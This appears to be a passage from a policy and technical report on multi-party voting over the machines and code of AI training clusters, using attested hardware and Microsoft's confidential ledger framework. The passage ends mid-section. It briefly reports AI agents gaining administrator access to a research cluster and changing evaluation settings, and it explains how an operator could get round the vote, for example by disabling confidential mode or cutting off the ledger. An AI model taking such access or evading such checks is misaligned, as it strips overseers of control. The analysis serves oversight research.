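# Multi-party voting over the nodes and code of an AI training cluster as a check on its operator

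## The operator's control of a training cluster and the proposal to share it

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that people can treat as a single system, even when its parts are in different places. Developers mostly put the machines in large data centres, because communication over distance is inefficient.

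The company that trains a model normally decides alone which machines belong to the cluster and what software they run. Under the proposed multi-party voting, governments, auditors or partner firms would vote alongside the company, and a machine could take part in training only if enough voters had approved it and its code. Attested hardware would enforce the result, so the other voters would not have to rely on the company's word. No known frontier training cluster works this way.

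In this report, the operator is the party that runs the cluster's machines day to day, usually the AI developer. An outside member is a voter independent of the operator.

### What the operator decides

Each computer in a cluster is a node, typically a server with several AI chips. To train a model, a researcher submits a job, which consists of a program, a settings file (specifying the model's size, the data and the length of training) and a request for some number of nodes. A scheduling program finds free nodes and starts the job on them. Administrators, who are fewer than the researchers, maintain the scheduler and hold credentials that let them log into machines, replace files and stop jobs. In an ordinary cluster, someone with those credentials can start a training run without anyone else knowing.

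Node admission is the step at which a machine joins the cluster and receives the keys it needs to take part, such as those that decrypt the training data or the saved state of the model. It happens repeatedly during a long run because servers break and technicians replace them. Code changes include edits to the training program and to the operating system, drivers, libraries and settings file it depends on, and any of these edits can alter what the cluster does. One changed line might switch off a safety test or send a copy of the model somewhere else. Most edits have no such effect, and a busy developer makes a great many of them.

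The vote would have to cover both the machines and the code. If members controlled only the list of machines, the operator could run any code on an approved machine. Control over the code alone wouldn't stop the operator from running the approved program on a machine it had rigged to leak the program's data.

### How a machine shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that is meant to keep the code and data inside it out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and of the administrator. Modern server processors have TEEs, and AI chips increasingly do too. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester singles out NVIDIA's H100 chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which checks at start-up that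 its firmware has a valid signature.

When a program loads into a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, called the program's measurement. This is a short string that changes if even one character of the program changes. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of the measurement the machine has loaded. The signing key traces back to the chip's maker, so someone elsewhere can check the attestation without trusting the machine's owner, though they must trust the maker.

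Suppose a server fails during a training run and a technician replaces it. The new server loads the standard training software into its TEE and requests keys from the cluster's admission service. The service sends back a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation. The server's processor then signs a report containing that number, the measurement of the loaded software (say, 7c41) and a public key that the TEE has just created. The admission service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the random number matches and finds 7c41 on a list of approved measurements. It then encrypts the cluster's keys with the new public key and sends them to the server, where only the software inside the TEE can decrypt them. If an administrator had first edited the software to copy the model to an outside address, its measurement would not have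 been on the list, and the service would not have sent the keys.

The protection attestation offers depends on who can edit the list of approved measurements. If the operator can, attestation guards fairly well against outsiders and mistakes but not against the operator, who can add a new measurement to the list. The proposal takes the list out of the operator's sole control. For example, adding an entry might require signatures from four of six members, with the operator holding fewer than four votes. The admission service would also have to run inside a TEE, with its own code subject to the same vote, because otherwise the operator could replace it with a version that skips the check.

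### Confidential computing with the roles reversed

The industry developed most of this technology for a different purpose, which it calls confidential computing: using TEEs to protect work while it is being processed. A bank or a hospital can then process its records on a cloud firm's machines without the firm being able to see them. Sastry and colleagues mention that cloud tenants want assurance that their provider is not stealing their intellectual property. In this arrangement, the customer's work is protected from the provider that owns the machines. The customer also chose the code, knows which measurement to expect, and can switch providers if the attestation fails.

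In a developer's own training cluster, the operator runs the machines and also owns the model, the data and the code. This makes the operator harder to check, and better chips alone would not fix that. A TEE protects a secret from the machine's owner, but this owner already has all the obvious secrets. Attestation does not stop a company from training its own model with its own code on machines that have no TEE switched on. The vote can constrain the operator only if the members control something that the training run needs and the operator lacks.

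The incentives also change, because a cloud customer wants the check to work for its own protection, while an operator may one day want it to fail. The operator also has the machines in its own building, where physical attacks on the chips become possible. The voters did not write the code they are voting on, so a matching measurement shows them which program loaded but not whether it is harmless.

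Ansari discusses a use of TEEs that lies between the two. A developer could prove to a regulator that a training run stayed under a limit on total computation, or that it never used a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model's weights (its learned numbers). This would give the regulator evidence but no power to stop anything. Ansari says even this use needs further research and development on AI chips. Commercial attestation is meant to secure clouds that many customers share, whereas a treaty inspector may face a state with physical access to the hardware. Ansari considers the gap between these two standards of security substantial but narrowing.

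### Four versions of the operator

"The operator" can mean very different opponents, and a vote that stops one of them may hardly slow another. Four cases need separate treatment:

1. A single insider, or a single AI agent working inside the company, who acts with stolen or misused credentials. The rest of the company would object if it knew.
2. A faction of leaders: a few executives who can give administrators orders and keep the board or their colleagues in the dark.
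3. The whole company, acting together with its staff, lawyers, money and buildings.
4. The company backed by its state, which adds the power to pass laws, compel suppliers and turn inspectors away.

The company itself wants the rule to hold against a lone insider, so its guards and logs and the insider's colleagues all help the voters. Even a second signature from another department would help, provided the stolen credentials do not also give access to the second signer's key. AI agents already pose this danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also changed evaluation settings on its research computers, according to a later company account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

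Internal signatures protect much less against a faction of leaders, who may have appointed the signers and can dismiss them. Here outside members begin to add protection that good internal security cannot. If the whole company is the opponent, members can no longer count on anyone inside to object, and the company could afford a second cluster. State backing removes some of the remaining restraints on a company, such as fear of its own courts, and puts pressure on any member subject to the same government.

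Ansari sorts adversaries differently, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states. This division reflects how much an attacker can spend on breaking the hardware. It is useful for choosing chips, but it leaves out how many of the operator's own people would have to cooperate, which matters a good deal for voting. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' methods do, rather than promise to make it impossible. That may well be enough for the first two versions of the operator, since somebody with authority in the company would act on the evidence. If the whole company is acting together, or has its state behind it, the evidence helps only if someone outside can impose a penalty.

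### From shared passwords to votes over training runs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists twenty-nine research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The twenty-fifth is "shareable execution control", which the paper illustrates with two fictional laboratories. The Alpha Institute worries about what the Beta Institute might do with a new AI technology, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in return for the same control over Beta's. Critch and Krueger hoped that such bargains would avert races and curb risk-taking by any one group.

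The simplest mechanism Critch and Krueger described is a program that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. A more general one is secure multi-party computation, a family of methods by which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Critch and Krueger doubted that cryptography would always satisfy the parties, given how often computer systems get hacked, and suggested that stakeholders might instead divide the system's physical components among themselves. They also warned that partners might halt the system so often that nobody would think it worth sharing. Once society depends on an AI system, the power to shut it down can be used for blackmail, so they wanted that power to be revocable and held only by secure and trustworthy institutions.

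In the Alpha and Beta story, the operator has a reason to agree because it gains some control over its rival in return. Most later versions lack such an incentive. When the voters are regulators or auditors who run no clusters, they have no similar control to offer, so the operator's consent has to come from law, a contract or some other benefit.

Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to training runs and computing power. Several parties, or a third party, would take control of a metaphorical "start switch" and decide through digital votes and vetoes how anyone may use large amounts of compute. They suggest multisignature cryptography, in which an action needs valid signatures from several keys. Chip makers would modify hardware and software so that AI chips begin processing a workload only when all the parties have signed it. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors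 or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the scheme speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. The nineteen co-authors also disagreed about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, were desirable. They note that voters would need enough detail to judge a run, but some of that detail is commercially sensitive. They also warn that a veto can concentrate power as well as spread it.

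The paper cites the permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent. As it describes them, these security systems require several authorised people to unlock a weapon before anyone can use it. The comparison is apt in one respect, since a soldier may physically possess the weapon and still be unable to fire it, and a voting scheme would likewise separate possession of a cluster from the authority to use it. But the state that owns the weapon installs the lock to guard against its own personnel and thieves, which is close to a company guarding itself against a rogue employee. The precedent offers much less support for the hope that outsiders could lock a cluster against the company that owns it, especially if that company has a government behind it. A weapon also stays the same from one year to the next, whereas the code of a training cluster may change within hours.

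By April 2026 the proposal had several variants, which Ansari groups under the heading of multiparty cryptographic control of training runs. Besides the version in which all required parties sign, Ansari cites Haydn Belfield's proposal that all parties approve large runs before they begin, and a design by James Petrie and colleagues in which chips need operating licences approved by all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Ansari likens the principle to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and rates the mechanism "speculative", the lowest grade on a four-point scale, for concepts without a clear path to implementation. On-site inspection of data centres gets the highest grade. Ansari writes that "No prototype exists" and lists unresolved questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals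 would add.

All the variants in Ansari's list place the vote at or before the start of a run, or on the licence to operate. Voting over nodes and code has to continue throughout the run, because machines and software change during it. Delay then matters much more, since waiting a week for each repair would make the cluster nearly unusable, while waiting a week before a run of several months is only a nuisance. Continuing votes of this kind are already used outside AI training, in confidential ledgers built on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, whose members vote on machines and code.

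### Prototypes since April 2026, and some near relatives

No known prototype or pilot has since put a frontier training cluster under multi-party voting. Researchers have built several of the components such a system would need, mostly for politically easier settings.

The closest work in form is *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), which slightly predates Ansari's survey. It presents a small system for federated training, in which separate institutions train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Several parties must approve a policy before it becomes active. A training request then runs only if it carries a signed token that fits the policy and proof that the sender is the token's rightful holder. The quorum controlled an actual training job, but the job used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in place of medical scans, with odd and even digits representing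 patient groups.

Node admission exists at larger scale in *Agora* (2026), a system for pretraining language models on contributors' machines across the internet. A service called the Authorizer authenticates each machine and checks that it runs an unmodified copy of the software before admitting it. The Authorizer can later bar a single machine or every machine under the same identity. The designers wanted a network with no leader during training but concluded that entry still had to be conditional. Because they gave control of entry to a single service, whoever controls the Authorizer holds the power that a vote would divide among several parties.

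Code is easiest to approve when there is little of it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept platform that runs only pre-approved training workflows, blocks users from executing anything else and signs a record of each run. It supports only classification and regression tasks in one software library, and it leaves TEEs to future work. A frontier developer could not work with so few workflows. For more varied code, *From Pilots to Production* (2026), on training across institutions, recommends that independent reviewers sign applications and that each site decide whose signatures it accepts. This spreads the work of review without a central authority. It is also a much easier problem than sharing control of one operator's cluster, because each site is protecting its own machines and data and can refuse to run the code.

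Other designs check the work afterwards. In *OVIG* (2026), a firm that trains a model for a client commits to a record of the run, and a committee then replays randomly chosen stretches of it. The firm gets paid only if every sampled stretch passes. Checking afterwards suits a commercial dispute, but it can't prevent the run itself from producing something dangerous.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* for a multilateral body that would rely on attested hardware and play a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but does not test the proposal.

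Frontier developers have begun to grant outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there examining training, evaluations and internal deployment, under rules that limit their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to tell the public about the limits of that work. The terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors in this position may discover that a run has gone wrong and may say so in public,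 but OpenAI still decides which machines run which code.

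## How members of a confidential ledger vote on nodes and code

A confidential ledger is a shared database that runs inside TEEs and keeps a permanent record of every change, so the company hosting it cannot read the contents or secretly alter them. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software for building such ledgers, is the most developed known system in which several parties vote on the machines and code of a running service.

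*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and gives the example of a banking application that a group of financial institutions governs together. Participants in such a service have one of three roles. Users send requests to the application, such as a transfer between two accounts. Operators, perhaps a cloud company, run the nodes. Members govern the service by deciding who may use it, what code it runs and which nodes belong to it.

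Each node holds a copy of the same data. One node, the primary, carries out users' requests and sends the results to the others. A change becomes final once a majority of nodes has it, which keeps the data consistent when a machine crashes. Control of the service depends on a separate majority of the members. One operator may run every node, so agreement among the nodes does not imply the members' consent.

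The members' rules are in the constitution, a JavaScript program that defines which changes members may propose and how many votes each needs. It contains a list of possible actions and three functions. Microsoft explains that `validate` checks that a proposal is well formed, `resolve` uses the votes to determine whether it passes, and `apply` carries it out if it does. Only `apply` can change the service's data. Under the default constitution, a strict majority of members can pass any proposal, including one to add members or replace the constitution.

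### A code update with five members

Suppose five banks, A to E, govern a payments ledger under the default constitution, and a cloud company with no vote runs the ledger's three nodes. The nodes run software with the measurement 51d0. The banks want to move to a corrected version with the measurement b92e.

Bank A writes a proposal, a structured document that names an action from the constitution and supplies the new measurement. A signs it with its member key and submits it. `validate` confirms that the action exists and that the measurement has the right form. `resolve` finds no votes yet, so the proposal stays open. Proposing does not count as voting, so A still has to cast a ballot.

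A ballot in CCF is a small program that reads the proposal and returns true or false. It can be a single line that always returns true, or it can set conditions. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* includes a sample ballot that accepts the renewal of a node's certificate only if the new one lasts at most 365 days. There is also a template that compares each part of a proposal with the copy the member reviewed. Every time a ballot arrives, CCF runs all the ballots for that proposal again on the service's current data. A bank could therefore write a ballot that approves one change only if another has already passed. If the other change passed later, the ballot would switch from no to yes the next time CCF ran it.

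Banks A and B vote yes, and C votes no. D then casts the third yes vote. The default rule requires more than half of the five members, so `resolve` accepts the proposal without E's vote. `apply` then writes b92e into a table of measurements that may join the service. Howard and colleagues print the few lines of code for this action, which mark the measurement "AllowedToJoin" and cancel any other open proposals. The proposal, the ballots and the members' signatures stay in the ledger in plain text, so an auditor can later see that C voted no.

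At this point the three running nodes still use the old code. The operator starts three new nodes with b92e and the members admit them, so the service temporarily has six. The members then vote to retire the old three. In Microsoft's *Code Upgrade*, a final vote removes the old measurement from the list. This vote would be easy to skip, but skipping it after a security fix would be dangerous because the flawed version would still pass the attestation check. During the whole procedure, changes to the data are interrupted only while a new primary takes over, typically for a few seconds.

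Some code changes don't alter the measurement. If the application is written in JavaScript, its code is stored in the ledger's database, and the measurement covers only the program that interprets it. Members still vote on such a change, through a different action, but someone who checked only the attestation would miss it. Similarly, the measurement of a training program would not cover a script or settings file that the program reads as it starts, so the vote would have to cover those files too.

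The processor also affects what the members approve. Howard and colleagues worked with Intel's SGX, where the list holds the measurements of individual programs. Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* now marks that list as deprecated. On AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine, CCF can check the virtual machine's measurement and the hash of a policy that specifies which software containers may run in it. According to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, members on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can approve an issuer instead of a virtual machine's measurement, and new nodes must then show that this issuer has endorsed their virtual machine. This saves a vote on every update to the virtual machine, but the issuer can then change that layer without asking anyone, so the operator couldn't be the issuer in a cluster meant to constrain its operator.

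### Admitting a node

With b92e on the list, the operator can start a node that runs it. Admission then goes as follows:

1. The TEE on the new machine generates a key pair. The hash of the public key becomes the node's ID.
2. The node sends the service an attestation that contains its measurement and ties it to that public key. The service checks the hardware's signature and looks for b92e in the table. Since version 6.0, as Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* describes, CCF can also require a minimum firmware version for each model of processor.
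3. If the node passes, the ledger lists it as "Pending". It does not yet have the service's keys.
4. A member proposes to trust the node, giving its ID. The operator in this example has no vote and cannot submit the proposal itself, so it has to ask one of the banks.
5. Three banks vote yes, and `apply` changes the node's status to "Trusted".
6. The new node receives two secrets that Microsoft says all trusted nodes share: the service's private key, with which it can prove to users that it belongs to the service, and the key that encrypts the ledger.

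Howard and colleagues tested this on a service with three nodes and three members. They killed the primary node, started a replacement, and used a single proposal to admit the new node and remove the dead one. The proposal passed on the second yes vote. Users kept writing to the ledger during the vote, so it grew by more than ten thousand entries between when the replacement was listed as pending and when it was admitted. The experiment shows that voting need not stop the service. It doesn't show how long institutions would take to decide, because a test program cast the ballots and every ballot returned true.

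Members voting on a node may not learn much about the physical machine. The node's ID refers to a key that the TEE has just made, and a node that crashes and rejoins gets a new ID. The operator can attach a label to a node, but members must trust the operator that the label is accurate. In a key-management system sold by the security company Fortanix, new nodes also wait as pending, but each is identified by a hash of a hardware identifier, and customers can require a quorum to approve the join. That approval applies to a particular piece of hardware, which is closer to what members would need if they cared which machine was in which building.

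A node still holds its information after it is removed. Members can therefore vote to change the ledger's encryption key, for example after retiring nodes, as Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* describes. The new key protects only later entries.

These votes do not apply to the first nodes. Until the service opens, nodes become trusted automatically, and the first one fills the list of acceptable values with those of its own environment, so in effect the operator chooses the starting code. Members can guard against this by inspecting everything before they vote to open the service. Microsoft's *Adding New Members* also requires each new member to sign an acknowledgement of the service's state before it can vote, ideally after auditing the constitution and the trusted nodes. If members of a training cluster signed without this audit, they would not have checked the first entry on the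 list.

### When the operator also has a vote

Microsoft's *Governance* describes two likely arrangements. In one, the operator is not a member. It can start the network, hand it over and propose new nodes, but it cannot change the code, the members or the users, so the other parties don't have to trust it. Maintenance is slower, because the operator cannot apply a security patch on its own and a replacement for a failed node has to wait for votes.

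In the other arrangement, the operator is a member that can approve new code and add or remove nodes without the other members' votes. Microsoft places such an operator inside the trust boundary, so the service's security depends on the operator's good behaviour.

The constitution can still forbid an operating member to add members or users, but Microsoft warns that the member's power to update the code weakens these limits. CCF enforces the constitution, so an operator that can approve any measurement can approve a modified CCF that ignores it. The operator would add the modified version's measurement to the list, admit nodes running that version and retire the old nodes. The other members could find the new measurement in the ledger, but perhaps only after the modified nodes had received the keys. Microsoft says work is under way on a service to mitigate the problem, and that the limits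 remain dependable as long as nobody updates the code.

This warning applies differently to an operator with one ordinary vote out of five. An AI developer with one vote would need two more to approve a measurement, so the danger would come from its influence over the other members.

Howard and colleagues also mention letting the operator alone add or remove nodes while other decisions still need a vote. This would suit a training cluster with thousands of servers, because the developer could replace a broken server within minutes, but only with one that ran approved code. But members would lose any say over where the machines were and who could physically access them, and attestation does not establish either.

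### Whom CCF trusts

In their threat model, Howard and colleagues do not trust hosts or operators to protect confidentiality, integrity or correctness. Nor do they trust the host's operating system, its other programs or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). They assume that a malicious host might alter the stored ledger or roll it back to an earlier version. They do not trust users either.

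CCF's guarantees depend on the assumptions that the hardware and its manufacturer can be trusted, that a TEE works as intended once it has passed attestation, and that the code inside it contains no mistakes. No individual member needs to be trustworthy, provided that the members are several independent parties and the constitution is suitable. CCF cannot check either condition. It identifies each member only by a key, so it could not distinguish five subsidiaries of one company from five rival banks.

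CCF depends heavily on trusted hardware. Its method for keeping nodes in agreement tolerates nodes that crash but not nodes that send false information. Methods that tolerate both exist, but they often need two-thirds of the participants to be honest, which Howard and colleagues consider unrealistic when the parties do not all run their own nodes. CCF instead relies on the TEE to make each node behave correctly. Since every trusted node has the service's private key and the ledger's encryption key, an attacker who extracted them from one TEE could read the ledger and impersonate the service. Adding nodes does not protect against this and gives attackers more targets. Howard and colleagues acknowledge past exploits against SGX and expect that more may come to light.

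Howard and colleagues trust the operator much more on availability, assuming that operators are "not deliberately attacking the availability (or performance)" of the service. Their model includes crashes and network delays but not sabotage, and they describe no specific defence against sabotage. The assumption is reasonable for a cloud company, because customers leave a service that keeps going down.

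The assumption matters for voting because the operator's nodes process the votes. In a three-node service, an operator that switches off two nodes prevents any proposal from passing. An operator that controls the network connection might also keep one member's ballot from counting by dropping that member's messages while letting the others through. The operator cannot forge a ballot in either case.

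In a training cluster, the developer gains nothing by blocking a vote on new code that it wants. But it may gain a great deal by blocking a vote to withdraw approved code that the members have found to be dangerous. It could cut off the ledger while training continued on machines that already had their keys. A working design would need those machines to lose their permission when they lost contact with the ledger. It would also help if the members ran the ledger's nodes on their own premises, because the developer could still disconnect its cluster but could not stop the members from voting.

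### Who votes in Microsoft's own services

Microsoft has sold CCF-based services that let customers check the code, but it has offered customers shared control only briefly. The clearest attempt was Azure Managed CCF, which opened in Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023). According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework*, Azure ran three or more nodes, and the customers agreed on a constitution and voted on changes to it.

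Even in Azure Managed CCF, the host seems to have been a member. The sample member list in Microsoft's *Add and remove members from an Azure Managed CCF resource* has two active entries, a customer and "Microsoft Azure", which is labeled as the operator. In that example, only Azure's entry has the type of key that a member needs to help recover the ledger after a disaster. The list does not show what Azure could do without the customer's vote, so we can't conclude from it that Azure controlled the code. But it is not a clear case of outsiders governing a host either. Microsoft is deprecating Managed CCF, with no further updates or support, and recommends that customers move to Azure Confidential Ledger.

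Microsoft still offers Azure Confidential Ledger. A node may join it only with a valid attestation and a measurement that the service's governance has allowed, according to Microsoft's *Establish trust on Azure confidential ledger*. Microsoft calls that governance auditable, but no known public document identifies who holds the votes. In 2024, Microsoft's *Architecture* page said the service would support a consortium of several parties in the future. By June 2026, the page no longer mentioned one.

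Microsoft probably holds all the votes itself, and customers can probably find out which code is running but not refuse a new version. If so, the service is good evidence that the machinery works in commercial use, since Howard and colleagues report that it relies on live code updates and node replacement, among other features. But it is weak evidence that a host will accept being outvoted, because a host with every vote can approve any measurement. Companies can also run the open-source software themselves, but no known public account describes a group of members overruling the operator of a CCF service.

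In an outside security review, *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), IOActive examined another Microsoft service built on CCF. It noted that the service's design in principle exposes CCF's interfaces for node management and governance alongside the service's own. IOActive classed this as informational rather than as a vulnerability. Still, attackers could target the voting system itself, and it would be a more valuable target in a training cluster than in most ledgers.

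### The same assumptions in a developer's cluster

Much of CCF would carry over to a training cluster. Administrators would still be untrusted, members would still have to be independent, and everyone would still rely on the chip maker, now for AI chips as well as server processors. The list of approved measurements and the public record of votes could stay the same.

CCF's nodes are copies of one another, while the machines in a training run each do a different part of the work, so the training machines could not usefully be CCF nodes. A more natural arrangement would put a small CCF service beside the cluster as its admission service, where training machines would get their keys. The service would be fast enough that the members' own review would be the slow part. In tests by Howard and colleagues, a five-node service inside SGX handled about 65,000 writes a second, far more than any cluster's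 repairs and code changes would require.

The assumption that the code is correct is much harder to accept for a developer's training software. CCF's designers kept the trusted software small, and the banks in the example would be voting on an application built for their own use. Training software is far larger, and it serves the developer rather than the members.

Trusting an attested TEE is also riskier when an AI developer has physical possession of the servers. A cloud company has physical possession of its servers too, but it has less reason to pry one open, because it would gain little from reading a customer's ledger and could lose its business if anyone found out.

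The largest difference is that refusing a node "Trusted" status, and so the keys, makes it useless in the banks' ledger but would not by itself stop a training run. If a cloud company started a copy of the ledger on unapproved code, it would not have the service's private key, so the banks' software would not connect to the copy. It would also lack the encryption key, so it could not read the existing data. A developer already has its own data and code, and its training run has no outside users who could refuse to connect.

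## What the vote must be able to withhold

The owner of a machine that the members refuse can still run programs on its AI chips. So a refusal stops a training run only if the run needs something that the admission service's keys unlock, and if the developer has no other copy of it and no easy substitute. A gated secret is a key or licence that meets these conditions and goes only to approved machines running approved code.

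The banks' ledger has such secrets, but a developer normally holds its own code, data and weights. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are generally hard to control, because people can copy them easily and one person's use doesn't interfere with another's. Chips are physical objects, so it is possible to keep someone from using them.

The law could also make a vote binding. A contract or statute might forbid the developer to run code the voters refused, and a court might fine it for doing so. The court would then enforce the vote, and the hardware would only supply evidence. That evidence would have a large gap, because attestations come from machines inside the governed cluster and don't cover runs the developer starts on other machines.

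### Clean rooms, where the members own the data

Joint approval of a computation is most developed in clean rooms, protected environments where several organisations analyse their combined data without seeing one another's records. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes a service for database queries that run inside TEEs. If a query uses data from a bank and a retailer, both must approve it before it runs. A third company in the same clean room needs to approve the query only if it also uses that company's data. Each owner also lists the columns of its data that queries may read. An implementation of CCF handles the approvals.

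The service was still in limited preview in 2026. Microsoft tells customers not to use it in production or for personal data, and organisations that want to train or fine-tune a model in a clean room must apply separately.

India's DEPA for Training was built for machine learning from the start. *DEPA-Training*, by volunteers at the Indian technology group iSPIRT, explains that the parties first sign an electronic contract stating in machine-readable form what each may do with the data. The data providers then upload encrypted datasets, which the clean room decrypts only after checking that the conditions hold. The published demonstrations use COVID-19 data, brain scans with tumours and records of credit defaults. Fine-tuning of language models was still a planned feature. At the end of a run, the trained model leaves the clean room and only the party that commissioned it can decrypt it,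 so a frontier developer in that position would have the weights.

Fed-BioMed, software for federated training in medical research, lets each hospital keep its data and train on its own machines. In *Fed-BioMed*, Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues (2023) wanted hospitals to have the right to approve, audit and monitor each training job, and to withdraw a dataset at any time. A hospital approves a training plan, and its machine compares the hash of any plan that arrives with the hashes of the plans it has approved. This was unusual at the time. Of four other frameworks that researchers had used in medicine, Cremonesi and colleagues found built-in control over models in only one. A hospital's refusal is effective here because the hospital owns the computer.

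A vote can alter the specification of an Azure clean room, so a member may worry that the others will change the rules after it has handed over its data. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Microsoft's design in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. In their alternative, the parties agree beforehand on a manifest that names the participants, the programs, the permitted data flows and who gets which output. One party locks the manifest into a virtual machine, which rejects any other manifest until someone resets it completely. The other parties send their data only after checking the hardware's attestation and the signed manifest.

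The prototype ran on a single 16-core server, in virtual machines with one or two processor cores, at most 4 GB of memory and no GPU. Thijsman and colleagues did not encrypt the connections or cryptographically check the participants' identities, and a real deployment would need both. A locked manifest would suit a training run whose code never changed. If the developer wanted to edit the code, every party would have to check a new manifest and send its data again, so any party could veto any edit.

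The members in all of these systems are protecting their own data. A hospital can approve a training plan once satisfied that no patient record will leak, and has no particular reason to ask whether the finished model could help someone break into a bank. A regulator or auditor voting on a frontier run would ask that question, but would probably have no data in the run to withhold.

### How much of a cluster attested hardware now covers

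None of these systems has handled anything near the size of a frontier run. A secret stays hidden from the operator only if every machine that decrypts it does so inside a TEE and the traffic between machines stays encrypted. A frontier run spreads one model over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a single unprotected link could expose part of the model.

Published statements about what the hardware can do go out of date quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) reported that NVIDIA had suggested its Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, but had given no public details. That August, NVIDIA supported confidential computing on Blackwell for one GPU at a time. Eight of its older Hopper chips could work as a protected group, but the NVLink traffic between them was unencrypted.

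Both limits were gone by 2026. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the Blackwell B200 for use with several GPUs at once, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* add the newer B300. Up to eight GPUs can share a protected environment with encrypted NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. All the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine.

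Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this slows training on one server with eight B200s. They trained two models, one with 41 billion parameters and one with about 43 billion, with and without the protection. With it on, a training step took 13% longer for the smaller model and 11% longer for the larger one, which has a different architecture. When the smaller model used a lower-precision number format that developers often choose for speed, the slowdown rose to 24%. All of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Engineers also lose some of the tools they use to find slow code, because confidential mode disables detailed profiling to keep protected data from leaking through it.

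Traffic between servers is a bigger problem. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid used. Data has to go from the GPU to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. The encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests, and the fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne mention carry ten times as much. Asad and Grunseid did not measure a run across several servers, so the slowdown is unknown. It could be severe for a frontier run, where servers exchange data at nearly every step. Asad and Grunseid expect the detour to disappear once GPUs and network cards support a new standard that lets both join the TEE.

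NVIDIA's next generation of hardware protects a whole rack instead of a single server. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has a trusted execution environment "at rack scale", and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance close to that of an unencrypted system. Frontier developers are already receiving the racks. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* lists OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta among the customers receiving them in 2026.

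Little public information is available about confidential computing (CC) beyond a single rack. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk that would cover the company's "multi-node solution for CC". They also listed open problems, including how to bind separate parts into one trusted system so that an attacker can't swap a part or pass off another machine's attestation as its own. Given the announcement, multi-node support may now exist, but there are no known published measurements from a large training run that used it.

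An operator can buy the racks without switching on confidential computing. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure. Cloud providers have customers who want protection from the provider, but no frontier developer is known to train its own models with confidential computing on.

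### An auditor refuses a new version

Suppose a developer and several outside members govern a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and new code needs the consent of one member, the auditor. A training run has been going for six weeks on code with the measurement 40fa. The developer proposes a new version, with the measurement 9c3e, which trains faster but drops a nightly test for dangerous capabilities. The auditor refuses, and 9c3e stays off the list of approved measurements.

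With no gated secret, a refusal delays the developer by little more than the time it takes to restart the machines. Confidential mode is a setting on each GPU, which Asad and Grunseid switched on and off between their test runs. Administrators could turn it off, load 9c3e as an ordinary program, give it the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) and continue training. A lone insider could hardly restart 1,250 servers unnoticed, but the company's leaders could order it.

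Members could tie one of four secrets to their vote. The outcome of the auditor's refusal depends on which one they chose.

| Gated secret | Who creates it | When a machine gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Key to someone else's data | The data's owner | When it starts approved code that uses the data |
| Key to the checkpoints | The admission service, inside its TEE | Each time it joins or restarts |
| Credential for links between machines | Security hardware in the machines, with the members' permission | When the cluster forms or changes |
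| Chip licence or signature | The chip maker, a regulator or the members jointly | At set intervals, or before each job |

In all four cases, the old version can keep running, at least for a time, because the members already approved it. An auditor who also wanted to stop 40fa would have to win a separate vote to withdraw it.

### Keys to other people's data

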